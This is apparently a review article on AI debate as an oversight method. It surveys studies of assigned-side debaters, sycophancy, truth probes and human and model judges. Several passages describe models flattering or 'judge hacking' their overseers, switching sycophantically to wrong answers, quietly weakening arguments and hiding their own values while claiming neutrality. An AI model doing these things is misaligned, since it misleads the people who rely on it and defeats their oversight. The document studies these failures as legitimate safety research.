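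One comparison avoids this problem, but its results are mixed. Dietrich replaced the fact-checker, Gemini, with a model from Perplexity and kept the same statements and prompt. On the German statements, the new reports listed 2.5 contradictions on average instead of 1.3, and the share of texts in which Claude stayed charitable fell from 48% to 33%, which looks like an effect of the evidence. On the English statements, the share rose slightly, from 39% to 45%. When Mistral Large played the charitable role, the change of fact-checker made no significant difference in either language. The significance tests also treat five runs on one statement as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

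The classifier matters most in Dietrich's comparison of Claude with Mistral Large, because Mistral Large classified both models' texts. By its labels, Mistral Large kept the charitable role in 67% of English texts and Claude in 39%. The paper reports no human labels that could show whether this skewed the comparison in Mistral Large's favor.

The two models also seem to fail differently. The reported figures imply that 57 of Claude's 92 failures were critical and the rest balanced, compared with 15 of Mistral's 48. In a debate, the judge hears only one case if a debater goes neutral, but two cases for the same answer if it switches sides.

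Claude's apparent concern for facts may partly reflect its values. With the revised prompt, Claude stayed charitable in 18% of its English texts on the ten most ideologically charged statements, and in about half of its English texts on the other twenty. All ten read like positions of the current American right, such as broad tariffs, ending diversity programmes and limiting press access to government briefings. It is unclear from the scores whether Claude judged these statements inaccurate or disapproved of them.

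Role instructions also produce more disagreement in some models than in others. In Dietrich's *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), a single model sometimes played all three roles. The system started a second round of discussion whenever the scores differed by more than a small threshold. On ten statements about economic and social policy, this happened in 47 of 50 runs when Gemini played every role and in 10 of 50 when GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 mostly gave the same scores whether its role was critical or charitable.

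### Six models that argued either side

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) found that models almost always argued the side they were assigned. The study used 220 questions without a correct answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and three models with public weights: Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B. To establish each model's own position, the researchers first made it pick a side on each question six times.

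In some new conversations, they asked for the strongest good-faith argument for one side, written as if by someone who believed it. In others, a user leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through, either as a general question or as a personal decision. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 for how strongly it supported either side, with positive scores for the replying model's own side.

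Every question produced two scores, one for each side the user asked for or leaned towards. Their average measures the influence of the model's own position on its replies, and half their difference measures the influence of the request. For example, Qwen's own position was that a small team should use a managed platform instead of Kubernetes, a more complicated system for running software. In one pair of replies, it scored +4 both when the user leaned towards the managed platform and when the user leaned towards Kubernetes, so its own position had an influence of 4 and the user's had an influence of 0. A perfectly obedient advocate would score +4 and −4, so its own position would have an influence of 0 and the request would have an influence of 4.

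When the task was to argue a side, the request's influence averaged 3.87 across all models and topics, and the influence of the models' own positions was close to zero. Those positions had more influence when users wanted help thinking. If a user leaned against the model's position on a general question, 46% of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16% if the user and the model agreed. Of the critical replies, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in numerical estimates, where Claude models claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased while their own values influenced the answers.

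Models differ in how much their own position influences their answers compared with the user's. On general policy questions, Grok's own position had slightly more influence than the user's (1.52 against 1.41), while Ministral followed the user almost entirely (0.30 against 3.04). Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both declined to reach a verdict in nearly nine out of ten replies, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on only 4%. A neutral reply therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model holds a position.

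Probes could still detect the three open models' own positions while the models argued against them. Pradhan and colleagues trained these linear *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell whether a request matched the side the model held. They performed well above chance on both arguments and advice. The researchers then pushed the activations along the direction the probes had found, against the model's own side. This reversed Qwen's replies to general questions, from +1.29 in favor of its own side to −1.76. The same push hardly changed Qwen's arguments for assigned sides, where the influence of its own side went from 0.03 to 0.50, and the other two models changed even less. The instruction to argue a side seems to keep the model's own position from affecting what it writes.

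Pradhan and colleagues told the scoring models to ignore argument quality and persuasiveness, so a weak argument can score 4 out of 4 if it supports the assigned side throughout. The study therefore shows that models argue openly for whichever side they get, but not whether they argue equally well for both.

### Is it the question or the task?

These studies may differ simply because models abandon false claims but not unpopular opinions. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the assistants' concessions came when they were defending falsehoods, which fits this explanation.

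Opinions may also be easier to set aside when a model is assigned the other side, because models hold them loosely. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 models on topics from economic policy to scientific consensus. Most models that seemed to have a position when asked directly ended up mirroring the user after a long argument.

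But both sets of questions include disputed policies, on which Claude kept Dietrich's charitable role least often. Models can also contradict plain facts when a role calls for it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models played characters such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer, and denied that the Earth is round or that it goes around the Sun. The researchers kept only questions on which all three models stayed in character, so the data can't show how often models comply.

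The task explains the gap better. On the same questions, Pradhan and colleagues' models obeyed almost completely when the user asked for an argument but only partly when the user asked for help. TRUST asks for a scored assessment, which is closer to advice than to advocacy, while an assigned-side debate is advocacy. If this explanation is right, debaters should usually defend false answers when told to, and concede mainly when the answer is obviously false. Neither study varied the task and the type of question separately, so the explanation remains an inference.

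### Winning with worse arguments

In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues compared how well models argue for and against answers they already hold. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One question was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for a clear answer in at most 50 words.

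The rewording check removed more than half of the questions and left 145. The models' answers were very stable when the researchers repeated the same wording, with an average entropy between 0.01 and 0.02. An even three-way split among the two answers and a refusal would give 1.10. But Carro and colleagues call their measure of belief relatively weak. It shows that a model answers consistently, which a model could do without anything resembling conviction.

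Before the sequential debates and the consultancies, each model was asked which side it wanted to defend. The prompt described a judge who would probably disagree with the answer the model already held. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed to prefer, but they rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

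The paper interprets this as sycophancy. However, the prompt also told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, so choosing the easier side was a sensible way to follow instructions. Either way, a debater's choice of side is a poor measure of what it believes when it knows whom it has to persuade. Some debaters also tailored their arguments to the judge's described personality, which was fictional. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective.

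Every pair of models debated every question over three rounds. In the sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. The simultaneous debates avoid this problem, and each debater argued both sides. Carro and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, in which a debater rated x points above another has a predicted chance of winning of 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)). The strongest debater, o3, was rated 111 and the weakest, Gemini, was rated −88, so o3 is predicted to beat Gemini 76% of the time.

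Each model then received one rating for the debates in which it argued for the answer it held and another for those in which it argued against that answer. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for the answer they held. The same pattern appeared in consultancy.

However, when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, it tended to rate the argument against the answer the model held as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. GPT-5-chat was not told which answer that was. Models were also more likely to attack their opponent when arguing against the answer they held. Carro and colleagues suggest that these arguments may resemble human lies, which take more effort and tend to be longer and more elaborate, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to language models.

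The judge's own opinions could explain both results. In the simultaneous debates, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its judgments, on average, whichever models were arguing. Making each debater argue both sides stops this from favoring one model over another. But it doesn't make the comparison between a model's two ratings fair, because the side a model believes may also be the side the judge prefers. For example, all these models would probably say that a judge shouldn't take a bribe, so a debater arguing against bribery would be defending its own view to Haiku, which already agrees.

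To see how large this effect could be, suppose the judge prefers the answer the debater believes on 80% of questions (an invented figure). A debater arguing for the answer it believes would then win about 71% of the time (0.8 × 0.845 + 0.2 × 0.155), even if its arguments were no better than its opponent's. It could also write better arguments for the side the judge disfavors and still lose most of the time.

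This may not be the whole explanation. The verdicts and the quality ratings came from different models in response to different questions, and GPT-5-chat was given single arguments without the rest of the debate. It may also have favored certain sides in the dilemmas.

Carro and colleagues take their results as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That seems too strong, since the questions had no correct answers and the judge's preferences could explain the wins. The quality ratings, if anything, count against debate. If models really do write clearer and better-supported arguments for answers they reject, then when the answer they believe is correct, the false side gets the better-written case, which lowers d in the toy model.

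### Does the model come to accept its role?

A model may begin to treat its assigned answer as true once it starts arguing, which would remove the conflict. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such a change in two models that played historical characters. They trained a probe on the models' activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They then used the probe to score false statements that a character would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They compared these with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

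Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B answer questions about its identity in character every time, but the probe still placed the character's mistaken beliefs close to the other falsehoods. Training Llama on 300 answers in the character's voice moved those beliefs only 0.05 towards the true end of the probe's scale.

The researchers also inserted a mistaken belief as the model's own statement, then replied that many experts disagreed. After this training, Llama stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were true both in the character's era and today. It often retracted the belief while staying in character. A more intensive method of character training had deeper effects. It produced a shift of 0.12, and the model stood by 62% of the mistaken beliefs. Assigned-side debates usually rely on prompts, which changed what the model said much more than how it represented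 the truth.

A probe may detect something other than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work, and each failed at least one of their three checks. In one check, the model had to add 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. A probe that tracks truth should score "(13)" higher than "[11]", while one that tracks obedience should do the opposite. Confusing obedience with truth would be especially harmful in an assigned-side debate, because the debater defending the wrong answer is doing as it was told.

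Von Klinski and colleagues also point out that the earlier study presented its statements as a user's words, not the model's. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with statements placed in the model's own turn, though the model hadn't produced them. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe to tell truth from obedience. It passed all three checks and separated true answers from false even during role-play, which supports the view that a model playing a part still represents the facts it is denying. Both studies used short statements, so a model that has spent several rounds arguing a case may behave differently.

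### What a judge can learn from a dropped side

If a model keeps its own view while arguing against it, it can reveal that view by dropping its assigned side. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model drops its side 40% of the time when the side is false and 5% when it is true. Dropping the side is then 0.40/0.05 = 8 times as likely if the side is false, so a judge who started at even odds and saw the model drop its side should conclude that the side is false with probability 8/9, or 89%. Keeping the side is weak evidence that the side is true, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1.

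In a debate, one model defends answer A and another defends answer B, and exactly one of the answers is true. If both models behave this way and their lapses are independent, the possibilities are as follows.

| What happens | Probability if A is true | Probability if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their sides | 57% | 57% |
| Only A's debater drops its side | 3% | 38% |
| Only B's debater drops its side | 38% | 3% |
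| Both drop their sides | 2% | 2% |

When both models argue their assigned sides, the judge learns nothing from their obedience. But in 41% of debates exactly one model gives up its assigned side, and a judge who picks the other model's side is right 93% of the time. A judge who followed this rule and guessed in the remaining debates would be right in 67.5% of all debates without weighing any arguments.

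Real lapses may be too rare to help this much. Jones and colleagues' assistants were more than 100 times as likely to concede when their assigned answer was false, but that ratio rests on a single concession by an assistant defending the truth. In 92% of the conversations where the assigned answer was false, the assistant never conceded. Pradhan and colleagues' advocates hardly ever wavered, and a prompt that forbids conceding is an attempt to remove the signal altogether.

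A lapse also reveals only what the model believes, which may be wrong. Suppose the model drops 40% of the sides it *believes* are false and 5% of those it *believes* are true, and that it is right about 80% of questions. It then drops false sides 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33% of the time and true sides 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 12% of the time. This makes it less than 3 times as likely to drop a false side as a true one, down from 8 times. When both debaters believe the wrong answer, the one assigned the truth is more likely to give up, so lapses become evidence for the wrong answer. Assigning sides was supposed to guarantee that the judge would hear a case for the truth on those questions.

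## Sycophancy toward the instruction, the opponent and the judge

A debater that drops its assigned side may be following the evidence, or it may be deferring to an opponent who sounds confident. People call many kinds of deference "sycophancy", so in a debate it matters whether the model is deferring to the experimenter who assigned its side, the other debater, or the judge.

Openly arguing an assigned side isn't sycophantic, because a judge who knows about the assignment won't mistake the words for the model's own view. In the Teena debate, the instruction to defend the isotope lesson contained no claim about the story, so it gave debater B no reason to change the answer it held. But if B took the assignment as a hint about what the experimenters believed, and so chose the isotope lesson when asked privately after the debate, that would be sycophancy.

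B can also be sycophantic toward its opponent. B has learned something if it changes its held answer because A has shown that the isotope conversation takes place at dinner, but it is being sycophantic if it changes its answer because A keeps repeating the claim confidently, even if A is right. Sycophancy harms debate most when a model gives up a correct held answer without a reason.

B may use simple words, lead with its best quotation and explain what an isotope is to help the judge follow the case. But if the judge thinks science fiction is mostly disguised science lessons, telling them they are right would be sycophantic, because that theory has no bearing on what happens in this story.

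### What a fixed side protects

The rules of assigned-side debate stop a model from openly conceding to its opponent. B has to keep defending the isotope lesson even if A's arguments have completely persuaded it, so the judge still receives both cases.

A rule against conceding keeps the debaters disagreeing, but it doesn't make their disagreement informative, because a debater that can't concede will hold out against good and bad arguments alike. A debater can also still give in without saying so, by arguing less well.

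Peer debate has no such rule, so it shows what happens when models are free to give in. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had groups of two or three models, in various combinations of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer multiple-choice questions and read one another's answers over five rounds. They focused on questions where the models disagreed at first and at least one was right. Their *disagreement collapse rate* is the share of these questions on which the group does not end up unanimously agreeing on the right answer. Their *negative agreement rate* is how often an individual model abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.

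When one of two Llamas started out right and the other wrong on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, both ended up right only 14% of the time (a collapse rate of 86%). The pair scored 83.7% overall, slightly below the 85.0% that one Llama scored alone. On MMLU Pro, a harder test of academic subjects, two Qwens scored about the same as one (66.6% against 66.5%) and had a collapse rate of 63%. Adding a third Qwen raised accuracy to 72.1% and halved the collapse rate.

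The name "collapse rate" is misleading because the rate also counts disagreements that continue. Two assigned debaters who never changed position would have the worst possible collapse rate, 100%, but the best possible negative agreement rate, 0%.

Yao and colleagues attribute the abandoned answers to sycophancy. They had GPT-5-mini read the exchanges and score each model from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for only echoing the others. Across the CommonsenseQA groups, models with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But part of this correlation is built into the scoring, because the prompt asks whether a model changed its response to match the others, which a model does when it adopts its peer's wrong answer.

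The researchers also controlled sycophancy directly, using prompts on an eight-step scale that ran from a "troublemaker", which put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, to a "peacemaker", which tried to please the other agents even at the expense of accuracy. Two Qwens did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, but their accuracy varied only between 82.0% and 83.9% across all combinations. For a Qwen and a Llama, accuracy varied between 79.0% and 82.1% and was highest when both were troublemakers.

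These effects are small, given that the instruction was to sacrifice accuracy. One reason may be that the models rarely began with one right and one wrong answer. On MMLU Pro, two Llama models failed to resolve an initial disagreement correctly on about 10% of the questions. Their collapse rate was 62%, which implies that they began with one right and one wrong answer on only about one question in six.

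### Groups that talk themselves out of the right answer

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested older and smaller models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Groups of three answered 100 randomly chosen questions from each of three tests, then shared their reasoning over two rounds. The researchers repeated this five times and compared each group's majority vote before and after. All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, seven on the academic test MMLU, and four on grade-school mathematics. In the worst case, a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU.

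The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, which could happen even if wrong answers were no more persuasive. A multiple-choice question has one right answer and several wrong ones, so a model that changes its answer at random will usually land on a wrong one. Three Mistral models fell from 34% to 24% on MMLU, about the score expected from guessing among four options, so their discussion may only have made their answers more random.

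A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. A model that switched may have been obeying the experimenters as much as yielding to social pressure from its peers. The experimenters in both studies told the models to use their peers' responses "as additional advice", and Wynn and colleagues asked for "an updated answer". *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) adds that earlier studies had no controls to separate the effect of what peers wrote from that of the prompt's structure, so extra text alone might be enough to make a model change its answer.

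Training that rewards answers people like can't fully explain why models give in to peer pressure, though people often blame sycophancy on it. *Not Just RLHF*, by Kumarappan and Mujoo, found that base models from four families, which had not yet had this training, followed their peers into error in the same way. The later training partly reduced the problem.

Pressure from a user can also spread through a group. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) asked four Qwen and two Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to assess a user's answer to a multiple-choice question. The answer was always wrong. Each model replied with one word, "correct" or "incorrect", then saw the others' verdicts and could change its own. Accuracy fell over the rounds. Models that changed their verdicts did so without seeing a peer's reasons, since they exchanged only verdicts.

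Kasprova and colleagues then ranked the models by how readily each endorsed users' wrong answers and showed the group these rankings. The majority's final accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points, and by 14 points on 15 new subjects.

The rankings may have helped partly by revealing the answer. "Incorrect" was the right verdict on every question, so any hint to distrust the user would have raised accuracy. The text explaining the labels gave such a hint by referring to users' incorrect stances. Random labels also tended to reduce agreement with the user, though less than the real rankings did.

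### How current models respond when a user pushes back

The models in those three studies are well behind current ones. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question. The user then pushed a particular answer three times, and the researchers recorded whether the model endorsed it at the end. The figures exclude conversations where the model endorsed that answer from the start.

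| What the user pushed | How often the model ended up endorsing it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a question of established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that a single clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes four or more clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

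The clearest evidence comes from the puzzles, where most of the models that gave in were following a user who sounded certain about a question the models couldn't answer. Each easy question was paired with a hard one about the same puzzle, with the same clues, and a program calculated the fewest clues needed to rule out the user's answer. When that number was 12 or 16, models gave in 48% of the time. On the hard puzzles overall, they gave in 3.5% of the time if they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time if they couldn't.

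More reasoning helped when it let the model find the answer. At their maximum reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles they finished, and neither adopted a wrong answer to any reasoning question. However, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models under pressure drifted towards the user's view as much as their non-reasoning counterparts did, and that giving in lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average.

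Models differ most on questions that have no answer to check. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side of a contested policy in 0.4% of conversations, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 51.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted a made-up figure, but Gemini 3 Flash did 35.6% of the time. Changing the model can therefore change the result more than changing the argument. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, plain repetition worked 15.0% of the time, compared with 13.2% for emotional appeals and 12.9% for fallacious arguments.

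Timing mattered more than wording. 84% of the answers that models had adopted by the end first appeared right after the user's first push. This suggests that a debater that still holds its answer after the opponent's opening attack will probably keep it. Yao and colleagues found the opposite trend among peers, whose sycophancy scores rose in later rounds. But those peers were also exchanging explanations, whereas the user in the newer study followed a fixed script.

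### When giving way is reasonable

An uncertain model sometimes should give way. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer to a two-choice question, and a peer that is right 80% of the time independently arrives at the other answer. If their errors are unrelated, the odds on the model's own answer become

(0.6 × 0.2) : (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 : 0.32.

Its answer now has only a 27% chance of being right, so it should switch. If it had been 95% confident, it should have kept its answer, which would still have had an 83% chance of being right.

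A model that is 60% confident in its answer should stay 60% confident when it learns that an opponent has been assigned the other side. Only the opponent's arguments can justify a change. A concession that is sensible in a peer debate can therefore be sycophantic when sides are assigned.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how much a model's tendency to yield to a suggestion depends on its uncertainty. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the model always gives the same one. They then had the model choose between four options, suggested a new option that was always wrong, and asked for a final decision.

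On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the new option 5.5% of the time when its entropy was 0 and 21.9% of the time when it was higher. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. Guo and colleagues classify switching at zero entropy as pure sycophancy and the rest as driven by uncertainty. They argue that studies that ignore this difference overestimate sycophancy.

However, the correction is often small. On medical diagnosis questions, the seven models switched 31.3% of the time on average, and 29.0% of the time when their entropy was 0. Zero entropy is also a poor guide to whether a model knows the answer, since a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times. Such a model may have good reason to reconsider when a new option appears, which could help explain why models in this study often switched even at zero entropy, while the newer models hardly ever gave up their answers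 to puzzles they could solve.

Guo and colleagues also found that models generally yielded more when the suggestion came from an expert, such as the attending physician. Some extra deference to a real expert is reasonable. But a debater could claim expert support that doesn't exist, and its opponent would have to know enough to object.

Models may not be trying to please anyone when they accept a wrong claim. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a claim supporting a wrong answer to questions that four recent models could answer correctly. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a credible outside source than when it came from the user. They followed it about as often when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would.

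An earlier result from peer debate fits this explanation. Wynn and colleagues told their models that they would be rewarded for each correct answer, to make agreement less attractive. The models abandoned right answers about as often as before, and sometimes more often. If they had been trying to please their peers, the reward should have helped, unless they ignored it. They may instead have given their peers' answers too much weight as evidence.

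If so, it will be hard to remove sycophancy without making models stubborn. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. In smaller open models, the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, and the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

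Stubbornness does little harm in a debater that isn't allowed to switch sides anyway, but it would be a serious fault in a model judge, which has to change its mind when it reads a good argument.

### Telling the judge what it wants to hear

A debater assigned a fixed side can still adapt everything except its answer. In one topic from Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates, a judge may wrongly believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. One debater must argue the true claim that US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for these aircraft. The other must argue that the policy only concerned exploratory research.

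If the second debater knew what the judge believed, it could praise the judge's scepticism and present each piece of evidence as further proof that the aircraft were never real. It would be flattering the judge while obeying the experimenter's instruction to defend its side. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs but didn't disclose them to the debaters, so we can't tell from their results how well this would work.

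A debater told to win has a reason to flatter the judge, who decides its score, even if it has no general tendency to please. Shapira and colleagues instead told their models that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may be why the audience made so little difference. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models given a description of the judge often chose to defend the side the judge seemed to favor, so models do use information about the judge when they have it.

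The toy model gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose the truth advantage d is 1, and flattery lets the debater on the judge's preferred side make its case seem 1 unit stronger. If the judge's prejudice is right, accuracy rises from 76% to Φ(2/√2), or 92%. If it is wrong, the two advantages cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. With prejudices that are right half the time, average accuracy falls only to 71%, even though debate does no better than chance on the questions where the judge most needs correcting.

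The honest debater can also tailor its case to the judge. If the judge remembers the crash of a supersonic airliner in 2000, the debater could begin with that crash as evidence that the aircraft existed. This is legitimate because the crash is relevant whoever is judging.

An experimenter could test for sycophancy toward the judge by assigning a debater the same side in two debates and telling it that the two judges hold opposite beliefs. If the debater changed only the order of its arguments, its examples or its vocabulary, that would be ordinary persuasion. If it asserted a fact to one judge and denied it to the other, it would be telling each judge what they wanted to hear.

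Hiding the judge's beliefs, as Carro and colleagues did, makes this kind of tailoring harder, but it works best when the judge says nothing during the debate, because a judge's questions can reveal their opinions. A debater trained on many verdicts could also learn which mistakes judges tend to make and exploit them to win, without knowing anything about the particular judge it faces. Researchers call this *judge hacking*.

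## What human and model judges do with two opposing cases

Judge hacking only works if a judge has habits that a debater can exploit, so it matters how judges choose between two cases. In one of the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried short debates on QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates did not make judges more accurate.

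Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In this setting, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. But when Kenton and colleagues showed the judge the same material as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat the judge answering alone.

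### What a hidden text adds

The judge in the Teena debate couldn't look anything up, so they learned something new about the story from every quotation. A lone consultant defending the isotope lesson would have quoted only Eddie's explanation. The passage showing that he gave it at dinner reached the judge only because an opponent had a reason to find it.

A judge with the whole story could have found the dinner scene without help. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakened when the judge could see the passage. This suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding evidence, not just by helping the judge evaluate it.

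Retrieval is useful in itself, since an AI system may know of a study or a line of code that its overseer has never seen. But in the tasks without a hidden text that Kenton and colleagues tested, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people who already had views on COVID-19, 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave a first answer, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The study collected 448 sessions of each kind.

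| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the gap for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

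Mainstream judges lost most of that accuracy when the consultant argued against a correct first answer. They kept that answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. This may be because sceptics trust advisers less. However, a test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two formats was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

Debate mainly protected answers that were already right. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

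Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than if they had always said 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

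The debaters and consultants had reference sources to cite, so the experiment partly resembled a hidden-text setting.

### Judges who knew little about the subject

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and gave the debaters no special sources. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. In one debate, one side claimed that a European fusion experiment had set a record by releasing 59 megajoules of energy, while the other claimed that the experiment had never produced any plasma.

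The study had 507 participants in five conditions, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The debate group's accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had balanced the sample so that about half the participants held a false general belief, such as that nobody has achieved controlled fusion, and written the false statements to fit such beliefs. Before the debate, people with a false general belief were right 20% of the time, compared with 61.7% for everyone else.

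A group that starts below 50% accuracy can improve by changing answers at random. In this group, 23 of the 92 people (25%) changed their answer. If they had done so regardless of the truth, accuracy would have risen by about 4 percentage points. It rose by 16, because 19 people switched to the right answer and only 4 switched away from it. This is good evidence that the true side had an advantage in these debates.

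It is less clear that debate beat consultancy. The p-value above compares the debate group with its own starting point. In their final answers, 53 of 92 people (58%) were right after debate and 39 of 80 (49%) after consultancy, a difference that would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The debate group's result is also not clearly better than tossing a coin. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives debate a lead of 18.8 points and a p-value of about 0.04, before any correction for multiple comparisons. That comparison allows for the different starting points, but it also favors the debate group because it started so low.

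Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. After a debate, confident judges were more often right. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75. An overseer could therefore act only on confident verdicts, but would have to discard many verdicts to do so. Fewer than three in ten remained when the cut-off was raised to 85.

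Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of reading a debate carries over to related questions. But the difference in accuracy between this group and the first debate group could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

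The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them. At least one statement they treated as true, that 3D printing has already made it possible to fabricate human organs, depends on what counts as an organ.

### Model judges that mostly know the answer

Carro and colleagues also had eight language models judge the debates. Each model judged nearly every debate twice, with the arguments in reverse order the second time.

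| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.40% | 62.80% | .17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.30% | 47.50% | <.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.20% | 58.60% | .48 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The models' training data probably included most of the facts, so a debate could raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started out almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 gained more than 5 points and Claude lost more than 6. So a model's knowledge of a subject is a poor predictor of how well it will judge a debate about it.

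The small open models had a cruder bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true case came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Showing each debate in both orders stops this bias from favoring either side overall, but the verdicts still depend heavily on the order.

### Judges with an implanted belief

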